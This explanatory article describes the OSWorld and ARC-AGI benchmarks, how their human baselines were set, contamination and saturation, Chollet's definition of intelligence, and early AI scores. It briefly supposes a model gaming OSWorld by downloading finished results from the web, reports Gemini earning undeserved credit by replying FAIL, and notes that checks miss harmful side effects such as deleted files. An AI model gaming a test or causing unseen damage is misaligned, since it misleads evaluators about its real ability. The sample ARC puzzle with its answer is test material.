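# Computer-use and abstract-reasoning benchmarks: what OSWorld and ARC-AGI measure, and how AI scores rose against human baselines

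## What the two kinds of test ask and what a human baseline is

OSWorld and ARC-AGI are two families of AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld tests whether an AI system can do chores on a working desktop computer. ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or, in the third version, from playing a game without instructions. Between 2024 and 2026, AI scores on both rose from far below the published human scores to around or above them, and the designers released harder versions.

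An OSWorld task starts with a request in everyday English and a computer on which some work is already under way. A review of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes one task in which a slide presentation is open and the request reads "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The AI system looks at the screen and sends mouse and keyboard commands until it declares the job finished. A script then checks the state of the machine. Most tasks are about this small and take a person a few minutes.

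An ARC puzzle consists of grids of coloured cells. In one puzzle from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, each example pairs a "before" grid with an "after" grid in which the red object has moved towards the blue one until the two touch. The test-taker has to work out this rule from the examples, then draw the whole "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every cell correct. The puzzle requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people acquire early and which includes notions of objects, counting and simple geometry. It doesn't require language or schooling.

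The two tests share almost no content. OSWorld tasks depend heavily on knowledge such as where to find a spreadsheet program's menus, which is useless on ARC. People read the tests together because the designers built both around tasks that ordinary people managed and AI systems of the time did not. In 2019, Chollet judged that a typical person could solve most of the ARC evaluation puzzles without training, and that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OSWorld* that students completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best of that spring's models completed 12.24%.

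### How a score comes about

A benchmark score depends on the set of tasks, the model, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, although headlines tend to name only the model.

Task sets under the same benchmark name can differ in difficulty. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) spread the 800 public puzzles of the first ARC across 1,729 people recruited online. On average, participants solved 76.2% of the training set and 64.2% of the evaluation set. An "ARC score" reported without naming the set is therefore ambiguous by about twelve points, at least for people.

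The software around the model, called the harness, determines what the model sees, remembers and can do during the test. On the first two versions of ARC-AGI the harness is simple. The model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, without tools, according to the *Official Testing Policy* of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run these tests. OSWorld needs a more complex harness because the model works as an agent, in a loop of observing, acting and seeing the result. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, reported in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on how many steps it was allowed. Inside Agent S2.5, a framework that organises the model's work, o3 reached 56.0%, so more than half of that score came with the framework.

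The gap between human and AI scores depends on how many attempts each puzzle allows. LeGris and colleagues found that people solved 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles on the first try and 60.2% within two, while a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% to 42.0%. The second try doubled the human lead, from about 9 points to about 18. "One try" also means something different for the GPT-4o system, which generated roughly 8,000 candidate programs before it submitted anything. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so its published figures don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

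ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 require an exact answer, so one wrong cell fails the puzzle. OSWorld uses execution-based evaluation, in which a script checks the final state of the computer, regardless of how the model reached it. A model can therefore get full credit for editing a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python and hardly using the mouse. The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), reports both full completion (the share of tasks on which every check passes) and a partial score (the average share of checks passed per task). Its best configuration, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%.

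### Held-out sets, contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Public benchmarks are at risk because developers train models on huge amounts of web material. All of OSWorld is public, and Epoch AI rates its contamination risk as medium. A model with internet access could also, in principle, find the benchmark's files during the test and download the finished result, though Epoch AI knows of no such case.

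The usual defence is a held-out set of test tasks that the designers keep from the public. ARC Prize has two such sets, called "semi-private" and "private". It shows the semi-private tasks to commercial models during testing, under agreements that the companies retain no data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It shares the private tasks with only a few trusted parties and uses them for its prize competition. Top scores count only on these two sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's report on that year's contest.

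Keeping test puzzles secret gives a benchmark only limited protection. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 reused the same 100 private puzzles and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the hidden puzzles, so teams can tune their programs to them without seeing them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a more direct sign of contamination. ARC files store colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 was given only the numbers, yet its reasoning used the ARC colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which the prompt did not contain. The foundation reasonably infers that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data, but this does not show that the model had met the hidden puzzles, because the public ones use the same code. The foundation itself worries that,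 if public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, a model can be trained on millions of machine-made variants and then need little reasoning on the real test.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. What saturation means depends on how hard the tasks are. Epoch AI interprets saturation on OSWorld as meaning that a model can do simple, realistic chores in Linux with popular open-source programs. The highest achievable score on OSWorld is probably below 100%, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. Chollet and colleagues write that people at the upper end of the intelligence range could solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort, so the benchmark cannot distinguish very able people from exceptional ones.

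### Ways to state a human baseline

A human baseline is the score people got on a benchmark. It depends on who took the test, how many tries they had, and how the testers combined the results.

The simplest human baseline is the average person's score, such as the 64.2% reported by LeGris and colleagues. Another is a skilled person's score. Two people who attempted the original private ARC puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and these figures were long used as "human level" on ARC. For OSWorld 2.0, the designers publish how long a skilled person takes, with a median of about 1.6 hours per task. This measures the length of the work but not how often people get it right. Testers can also pool a panel's results and count a task as solved if anyone on the panel solved it. Chollet did this in 2019, when he reported that at least one of three high-IQ people had solved each ARC task. A stricter version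 requires at least two people to solve the task.

An invented example makes the differences visible. Five people each try four tasks, and a 1 marks a success.

| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| People who solved it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

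Suppose the designers also want only tasks that at least two people can solve. They remove task 4, which only Ana solved, and recompute everything from the same answers.

| Way of stating the baseline | All four tasks | Without task 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40% | 47% |
| Median person | 50% | 67% |
| Best single person | 75% | 67% |
| At least two people solved it | 75% | 100% |
| At least one person solved it | 100% | 100% |

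The designers can truthfully write that people solve 100% of the three remaining tasks, even though none of the five people solved all three. An AI system that solved two of them would match the best of the five people. It would score 33 points below the published human figure but 20 points above the average person in the group.

The same gap appears in the real data. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, the average person solved 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles, while 98.8% were solved by at least one person. About ten people had three tries each at every puzzle, so the higher figure pools about thirty tries per puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so the 100% figure results from that selection. On the remaining tasks, 75% of human attempts succeeded when aggregated by task, and 66% when each test grid was counted separately.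 Pooled figures are good evidence that the tasks are solvable but poor evidence of what one person would score, which is the natural comparison for one AI system taking the test alone.

A baseline can also change after publication. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number a human needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the human baseline changed from the second-best person on each level to the median person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lowest action count could depend on luck, because on at least one level an early blind choice could put it out of reach however well someone played afterwards. The change seems sensible, though it also made the baseline easier to reach. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the median includes only players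 who completed the level, so it leaves out people who got stuck.

The human scores are not interchangeable, because the groups tested differed in both ability and motivation. The students in the study by Xie and colleagues majored in computer science but had never used the programs they were tested on. Professional image editors would presumably have done better on the image tasks, and many office workers worse on the programming tasks. LeGris and colleagues paid online workers $10 for five puzzles (some early participants had ten), plus a possible $1 bonus. Of the 946 people on the evaluation set, 242 left their data incomplete, so the average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how those people would have done. For ARC-AGI-2, volunteers came to a conference room and received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each correct task.

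*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to say which human population serves as the reference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also says developers should justify any summary figure that is neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model. Although the standard was not written for puzzles or desktop tasks, this last requirement covers comparisons such as a pooled "100%" beside a single model's score.

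### The versions

A score also needs a version and a date. OSWorld-Verified is the easiest version to miss because it replaced the original in place. XLANG Lab worked through about 300 reported problems and repaired tasks and scoring scripts, but kept the old estimate of about 72% as the human reference. Many people still call the repaired benchmark OSWorld, according to Epoch AI, and the maintainers have since changed about a tenth of the instructions. Later comparisons on OSWorld therefore usually compare a model's performance on the repaired tasks with students' performance on the original ones. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page dates the repair to 28 July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 to 26 June 2026.

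| Date | Version | What the test-taker does | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ARC, now ARC-AGI-1 | Infers the hidden rule of a coloured-grid puzzle | At least one of three people solved each task |
| April 2024 | OSWorld | Carries out short chores on a desktop computer | Computer-science students new to the software |
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Solves grid puzzles that often combine several rules | At least two members of the public solved each task |
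| July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Carries out the OSWorld chores after repairs | The student figure from 2024 |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions or a stated goal | Number of actions, at first of the second-best person, since April 2026 of the median finisher |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Completes long workflows, most of them across several programs | Working time of a skilled person |

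## 2019–2023: Chollet's theory and the first ARC puzzles

Chollet (2019) designed ARC to go with a theory of intelligence. AI researchers had long measured progress by building machines to do well at tasks that seemed to require intelligence, such as chess. Chollet objects that developers can produce skill at any single task by building in knowledge or supplying training data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on rules its engineers had written. A program that only stores past cases and returns the answer to the most similar one can also reach any level of skill if it has enough cases, but it learns nothing it could use on other tasks.

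A more recent example in the paper is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at champion level after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it. People aren't born knowing such a game and don't live long enough to practise that much, so their skill at it is fair evidence of intelligence in a way that a machine's skill is not.

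Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He treats skill as a product of intelligence, so skill at one task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning many new tasks.

### The formula

In simplified form, the measure is:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

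The units come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For each task, Chollet takes the shortest program that performs it well enough, and expresses generalization difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of that program's length. The value of the skill is a weight that the tester gives to the task.

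In an invented example, learners A and B both reach the required skill on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The tester gives the task a weight of 1.

| Term | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | Part of the solution still missing if one has the learner's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly | 500 bits, or 0.5 | 500 bits, or 0.5 |
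| Priors | Part of the solution that the learner contains before training | 200 bits, or 0.2 | 200 bits, or 0.2 |
| Experience | Relevant information that the learner receives in training and does not yet have | 800 bits, or 0.8 | 2,300 bits, or 2.3 |
| Result | | 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 |

B's experience exceeds the whole solution because B failed to absorb much of the material and had to receive it again. Both learners end up equally skilled, but A scores two and a half times as high. If the method that works in training also works unchanged in the test, the generalization difficulty is zero, so the task adds nothing to the score, however well the learner performs. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the skill.

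Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should choose tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, fix the prior knowledge, and allow the system little experience.

The formula also has no term for computing time, although Chollet mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency one might measure. ARC Prize (2024) later used the same definition to justify limits on computing power in its contest, arguing that without efficiency one could build intelligence by brute-force search. The definition supports this argument only loosely, because the formula counts information, while brute-force search mostly wastes computation.

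The definition has had a mixed reception. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

### The puzzles

ARC is a practical substitute for the formula. *PotARCin* (2026), which revisits the first ARC now that models have nearly saturated it, equates the example grids with the formula's experience and the rule the solver infers from them with the new skill. "Acquiring a skill" therefore happens within a single puzzle, not over months of training.

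The priors come from core knowledge, an idea from developmental psychology that Chollet divides into four groups: objects (which hold together, persist and affect each other by contact), goal-directed action, counting with small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Goals can figure even in still pictures, because people readily see some pairs of grids as the start and end of an action. If a puzzle needs only these priors, a person and a machine can in principle start with the same knowledge.

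Chollet made 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept hidden. A puzzle has about three example pairs on average and usually one test grid. Grids measure from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The test-taker has three tries at each test grid and must build the answer grid from scratch, including choosing its height and width. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

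In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave participants a warm-up puzzle whose rule also works on very small grids. In the version below, R is red, C is cyan, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty black cell.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
before    after       before    after       before
. . C .   . . C .     . C . .   . C . .     . . . C .
R . . .   R R Y R     . . . .   . C . .     . . . . .
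. . . .   . . C .     . . . .   . C . .     R . . . .
. . . .   . . C .     R . . .   R Y R R     . . . . .
```

. . . . .
```

After the first example, a solver might suppose that the third cell of the second row always turns yellow. The second example rules this out. In both examples, red fills its row, cyan fills its column, and the cell where they cross turns yellow. The answer to the test is therefore:

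```
. . . C .
. . . C .
R R R Y R
. . . C .
. . . C .
```

Another rule, which ignores colour, fits the examples equally well. Any mark on the left edge fills its row, and any mark on the top edge fills its column. Both rules give the same answer here, so a correct grid doesn't show which one the solver used.

Memorized answers are useless on this puzzle. Neither example answer is the right size, and there are 10²⁵ ways to colour a grid of 25 cells in ten colours. Memorizing the rule doesn't help with the next puzzle, which has a different rule. General knowledge does carry over, such as the idea that a line can continue until it reaches an edge, but the test is designed for solvers who already have it.

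Chollet listed several limits to this protection. A thousand puzzles might share enough concepts for someone to find a shortcut that required no intelligence, and he planned public contests partly to expose such shortcuts. Scoring each puzzle as right or wrong loses detail. The benchmark also does not measure how much generalization a puzzle requires, although that is a central term in the formula.

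Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and he called for large studies on people like those psychologists use to validate their tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may lead researchers to measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize was much more confident when it launched its 2024 contest. It claimed, with no evidence beyond the nature of the puzzles, that a solution to ARC would at a minimum fix the hallucination and inconsistency that make users distrust AI.

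### How people did

One person had designed all the puzzles, so it was unclear whether an average person would do much better than the machines had in 2020, when their scores were low. Johnson and colleagues tested 95 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They drew 40 puzzles at random from the training set, after excluding those with multiple test grids or an answer larger than 15 by 15 cells. Each person worked on ten puzzles, with three tries at each, and learned after every try whether the answer was right.

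The average success rate per puzzle was 83.8%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 80%. The most common individual score was ten out of ten. Even on the hardest puzzle, 38.1% of people succeeded. Puzzles involving logic, rotation or reflection tended to be hardest, while simple colour changes were easier.

This sample was small and probably easier than the full set, since it left out large grids and the whole evaluation set. For the H-ARC study, LeGris and colleagues recruited from the same marketplace but tested all 800 public puzzles, and found lower averages of 76.2% and 64.2%. Nobody solved ten of the puzzles, but so few people tried each one that they may still be within human ability.

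Scores varied widely between participants. On the evaluation set, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Most tried only five, so some of this variation comes from which puzzles they happened to get. LeGris and colleagues could not explain why the evaluation set is harder. Its answer grids are larger on average, but within that set people did about as well on large grids as on small ones. The researchers also warn that the average reflects the performance of internet workers at a particular rate of pay, and that paying only for correct answers might have changed it. They consider the finding that nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one participant more durable than any average.

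Reported times per puzzle also differ. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first ARC. LeGris and colleagues measured 4 minutes 19 seconds per try on the training set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation set, including the time spent drawing the answer. For puzzles that people went on to solve, they estimated thinking time alone at 1 minute 6 seconds and 1 minute 37 seconds, respectively. Thirty seconds therefore looks too low for ordinary participants, though it may be right for quick ones.

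### The 85% target and the 98% panel

Two other numbers have served as the human level on the first ARC, and neither is an average over ordinary people.

When ARC Prize opened its contest in June 2024, it set the grand prize threshold at 85%, which it described as average human performance on the public evaluation set. Nobody had published such a measurement, and a day later ARC Prize admitted the error, explaining that existing studies had covered only the easier training set. The 85% figure probably came from the 83.8% that Johnson and colleagues found on 40 training puzzles.

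The organisation kept the target but called it "somewhat arbitrary". It had considered requiring 95% to 100%, because people had checked by hand that every puzzle was solvable. It chose 85% because of the published research, and because that score seemed high enough to count as a solution while allowing for flaws in the benchmark.

Three months later, the H-ARC study provided the missing human average, which was about 21 points below the target. If the private puzzles are about as hard as the public evaluation set, a machine could have scored well above the average online worker and still missed the prize. The target makes sense as a definition of "solved", but it is a poor estimate of what people typically score.

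ARC Prize's leaderboard labels the 98% score "Human Panel". According to *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it is the score of one of the two early testers, who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The word "panel" is misleading, since pooling the two testers' answers would have given 100%. The 98% figure is probably about right for an able and patient person, though two people are a very small sample. The average online worker scored more than 30 points lower on puzzles that were meant to be comparable.

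### Program search, from 20% to 34%

The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with $20,000 in prizes. It drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The winning entry searched for a short program that turned every example input into its output, rather than learning from data as a neural network does.

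Such a search starts with a library of small functions that a programmer writes by hand. Johnson and colleagues give "Move", "getSize" and "count" as examples from the winning entry. The computer combines functions into candidate programs, runs each one on the example inputs and discards it if even one cell is wrong. It then runs the remaining programs on the test input and submits their output. The search would solve the small puzzle above if the library contained separate functions for extending red marks sideways, extending cyan marks up and down, and colouring crossings yellow.

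The search finds nothing if the library lacks a function that the rule requires. Even with a good library, the number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the program. Fifty functions give 2,500 programs of two steps, about 6 million of four steps and more than 15 billion of six steps. The search therefore cannot solve puzzles whose rules take many steps, and a faster computer lengthens the programs it can cover by only a step or so.

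Chollet had sketched a similar solver in 2019, but his would also reuse pieces of programs that had worked on earlier puzzles and learn which programs were likely to be right. He did not expect that choosing the shortest program that fit the examples would work well on the test grids.

By Chollet's theory, even the 20% score overstates the winning program's intelligence. Much of its skill came from the programmer, who had thought about which operations ARC puzzles tend to use and written them into the library. In Chollet's formula, these operations count as priors and lower the result, but ARC scores are not adjusted for them. The same program did better on public puzzles, solving 57.5% of the 40 training puzzles that Johnson and colleagues gave to people, compared with 21% of the contest's test set. The training puzzles are easier, and anyone writing a library could study them first.

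Hand-built search remained the main approach for the next three years. Lab42, a Swiss organisation, held two more contests, called ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By the end of 2023 the best score was 34%, and ARC Prize notes that the program behind it used all the computing time the rules allowed. The organisers doubled the allowance for 2024.

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best ARC score stayed around 34%. Chollet and colleagues take this as evidence that size alone doesn't produce the ability that ARC tests. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 34% came from a contest with tight computing limits. The organisers also had no separate hidden set for testing commercial models until ARC Prize introduced one in mid-2024, a few months before OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75%. *ARC-AGI-3*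 gives the claim better support, reporting that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on the first ARC when they answered without a reasoning phase.

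## April 2024: OSWorld puts agents on a working desktop

When the best score on the first ARC was 34%, other researchers were testing whether language models could operate software, mostly in a web browser. MiniWoB++ has 125 small web tasks that an agent performs by clicking and typing. Mind2Web (2023) has 2,350 tasks with recorded demonstrations and tests whether a model can predict the next step. WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates, on websites that respond to the agent's actions.

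Xie and colleagues objected that a recorded demonstration shows only one way to do a task, so a model that finds another correct way loses credit. They also objected that interactive benchmarks, which avoid this problem, limit which programs and actions an agent can use. In MiniWoB++ and WebArena, for example, an agent can't right-click, or hold down Ctrl while clicking to select several items. None of the 17 earlier benchmarks in their comparison had tasks that cross from one program to another.

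OSWorld, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024, gives the agent a whole operating system. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) extends the same framework to Microsoft Windows. It credits OSWorld and AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phones, as the first to use a real operating system.

### One task from setup to score

OSWorld's documentation includes the complete file for one task. In it, a user has a blog post open in Chrome and wants to save it to the desktop as a PDF, with the default filename and margins set to none.

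The task takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Any damage the agent does stays inside it, and the testers can restore the machine from a saved snapshot. Setup commands start Chrome and open the blog post. Xie and colleagues wanted agents to start in the middle of someone's work, because people often need help when programs are already open. Their tasks have 302 different starting states.

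The agent receives the request and an observation of the machine, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. An accessibility tree is a text description of the screen that operating systems provide for assistive software. It lists each element, such as a button, with its name, position and size. A full tree can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The testers therefore filter out hidden or inactive elements, which brings about 90% of trees below 6,000 tokens.

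The agent replies with Python code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. For the PDF task, it might press Ctrl+P to open the print window, then click the margins menu at a particular pixel. The virtual machine runs the code, and the agent gets a new observation. The agent can also reply WAIT, DONE or, if it judges the task impossible, FAIL.

In the 2024 tests, Xie and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps or 30 minutes. One step can contain several clicks, and they considered 15 steps enough for most tasks. The model received only its three most recent observations and actions.

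When the agent stops, a script checks the result. For the PDF task, the script fetches the file from the desktop, makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares the two. The script accepts only one filename, which comes from the title of the blog post. If the blogger changed the title, Chrome would suggest a different name and a correct solution would fail.

Other tasks need other kinds of evidence. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the script reads the browser's cookie data to check whether the agent has removed Amazon's cookies. To check whether the agent has added recipients to a draft email, the script reads the address field from the accessibility tree, so the agent doesn't have to send the email. OSWorld has 134 such checking functions, compared with 5 in WebArena.

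The scripts check only the final state, so they largely miss damage done along the way, a limitation Xie and colleagues acknowledge. A script that compares two PDFs wouldn't detect that the agent had also deleted the user's photos.

### The formal description

Xie and colleagues describe the tasks formally as a goal-augmented partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state, and "goal-augmented" means that the reward depends on a stated goal. The process has eleven components:

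> (S, O, A, T, Ω, r, γ, ρ₀, G, p_g, φ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| S | All possible states of the computer, including what is not on the screen | Every combination of files, settings and open programs |
| O | All possible observations | Screenshots and accessibility trees |
| A | All possible actions | Mouse and keyboard commands, WAIT, DONE and FAIL |
| T: S × A → S | Transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action | Pressing Ctrl+P leads to a state with the print window open |
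| Ω | Observation function, which determines what the agent can observe in a state | The print window is visible, but the contents of a closed folder are not |
| r: S × A × G → [0, 1] | Reward function, which gives a number from 0 to 1 | 1 if the script accepts the PDF |
| γ | Discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | No effect on the published success rates |
| ρ₀ | Probability distribution of starting states | Chrome is open at the blog post |
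| G | All possible goals | Requests in everyday English |
| p_g | Probability distribution of goals | The request for a PDF is one of those in the benchmark |
| φ: O → G | Function that maps observations to goals | An observation of the finished PDF corresponds to the request for it |

At each step t, the agent receives observation oₜ and chooses action aₜ. The computer then moves to state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives observation oₜ₊₁. The reward is zero until the final step, when the agent earns 1 for a complete solution, a fraction for a partial solution in some tasks, or credit for replying FAIL to an impossible request.

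A model's overall score is its average reward. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that involve several programs. That is about a tenth of the full reward for one task, which is possible only with partial credit.

OSWorld's formal description assumes that the current state and the agent's action fully determine what happens next, but the benchmark includes live websites, which can change while the agent does nothing.

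### The tasks

Nine computer-science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours over three months building the tasks. Xie and colleagues took most requests from help forums, tutorials and similar sources, and adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks, including Mind2Web. They found few online examples of tasks that use several programs, so they devised many of those themselves. For each task, two co-authors who hadn't worked on it then tried it out.

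| Program | Use | Tasks | Of which impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several programs | Work that crosses from one program to another | 101 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Calc | Spreadsheets | 47 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress | Slides | 47 | 0 |
| Chrome | Web browsing | 46 | 3 |
| GIMP | Image editing | 26 | 10 |
| Operating system | Files, settings and terminal | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Writer | Documents | 23 | 1 |
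| VS Code | Programming | 23 | 5 |
| VLC | Video and audio | 17 | 3 |
| Thunderbird | Email | 15 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **369** | **30** |

The impossible tasks require features that a program no longer has or never had. Users had asked for some of these features on forums.

Eight of the 369 tasks use Google Drive and can fail to load because of network problems. Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave out these eight, so many published scores cover 361 tasks.

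All these tasks run on Ubuntu, a free version of Linux, because a public benchmark built on Windows or macOS would have raised copyright problems. In 2023, about 3% of desktop computers ran Linux and about 70% ran Windows. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 tasks for Windows as a separate set. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 4.88% on the Ubuntu versions and 2.55% on the Windows versions, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two. Xie and colleagues conclude that findings on one system carry over reliably to the other, but the scores are weak evidence for this because they are equivalent to about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows.

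### Where the 72.36% comes from

Xie and colleagues describe the students whose scores form the human baseline as new to both the tasks and the software. The students had very likely used Chrome before, so the description probably fits programs such as GIMP and Thunderbird better.

The OSWorld paper does not give the number of students or how many of them tried each task. The published percentages suggest one scored attempt per task. In Thunderbird, for example, students succeeded on 46.67% of 15 tasks, which is 7 tasks. The results for the other programs also correspond to whole numbers of tasks, and the total across all programs is 267 successes out of 369, or 72.36%.

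People took a median of 112 seconds per task, and many tasks took 15 minutes or more. Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions. They took a median of 35 seconds and completed 88% of the tasks, so OSWorld was harder for people as well as for machines.

Students solved 84.9% of the tasks that took less than a minute and 81.1% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 49.6% of the longer ones. The longer tasks account for more than half of the failures. Xie and colleagues call this decline "slight", although it is more than 30 points. The time bands don't measure difficulty independently, though, because an easy task would fall into a slower band if the student got stuck on it.

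Human success also varied by program, from 46.7% in Thunderbird and 61.7% in the spreadsheet program to 80.9% in the slide program. Xie and colleagues describe human performance as consistent across types of task, at around 70%. That holds for their five broad task groups, but the groups hide the differences between programs. Thunderbird has few tasks, so its low figure could be partly due to chance.

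Nobody published an analysis of why the students failed. Epoch AI assumes the failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation on difficult tasks, and faulty tasks. It also suggests that many of the long completion times came from people learning unfamiliar programs. From the 72% success rate, it infers that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of tasks, but the share could be higher because a student can guess what an ambiguous request means and pass.

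The 72.36% is best understood as the success rate of computer-science students on a single attempt, mostly in software new to them. It doesn't measure how they would have done after a week of practice or, because each task was attempted only once, how much people differ. Even if the students were equally able, chance alone could shift a rate based on 369 attempts by almost five points either way. The designers were still repairing tasks during the human study, so some students may have attempted slightly different versions from the published ones.

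### The first machine results

Xie and colleagues tested models with four kinds of input: the screenshot, the accessibility tree, both together, and a method called Set-of-Mark. Set-of-Mark draws numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot, so that the model can name a number instead of working out coordinates.

| Input | Range of scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 1.61–12.24% | GPT-4 |
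| Screenshot | 1.11–5.80% | Gemini Pro Vision |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 1.32–12.17% | GPT-4V |
| Set-of-Mark | 0.99–11.77% | GPT-4V |

GPT-4 achieved the best result, 12.24%, using only the accessibility tree, with no screenshot. GPT-4V did no better with the same kind of tree plus a screenshot, and it scored 5.26% with a screenshot alone. Xie and colleagues still regard screenshots as the right input in the long run, because some programs provide poor accessibility trees or none.

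These scores are even less impressive than they look, because an agent that replied FAIL to every request would score 8.1% by being right about the 30 impossible tasks. Only 5 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored higher than that, and none of the 5 used screenshots alone.

Xie and colleagues observed that Gemini tended to reply FAIL when it had only screenshots, and that this earned it undeserved credit. Its best program in that setting was GIMP, where it passed 6 of 26 tasks, and 10 of those 26 are impossible. Its lead among the screenshot-only models may therefore reflect how often it replied FAIL more than any skill at operating the programs.

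The gap between people and machines depended heavily on the program:

| Program | Students | GPT-4, accessibility tree | GPT-4V, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several programs | 73.3% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| LibreOffice Calc | 61.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 80.9% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Chrome | 78.3% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| GIMP | 73.1% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Operating system | 75.0% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
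| LibreOffice Writer | 73.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| VS Code | 73.9% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| VLC | 70.6% | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| Thunderbird | 46.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Models did worst in the office programs and on tasks that spanned several programs. They did better where typed commands could replace clicking. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a screenshot and accessibility tree, got the highest score in any category, 41.7% on the operating-system tasks.

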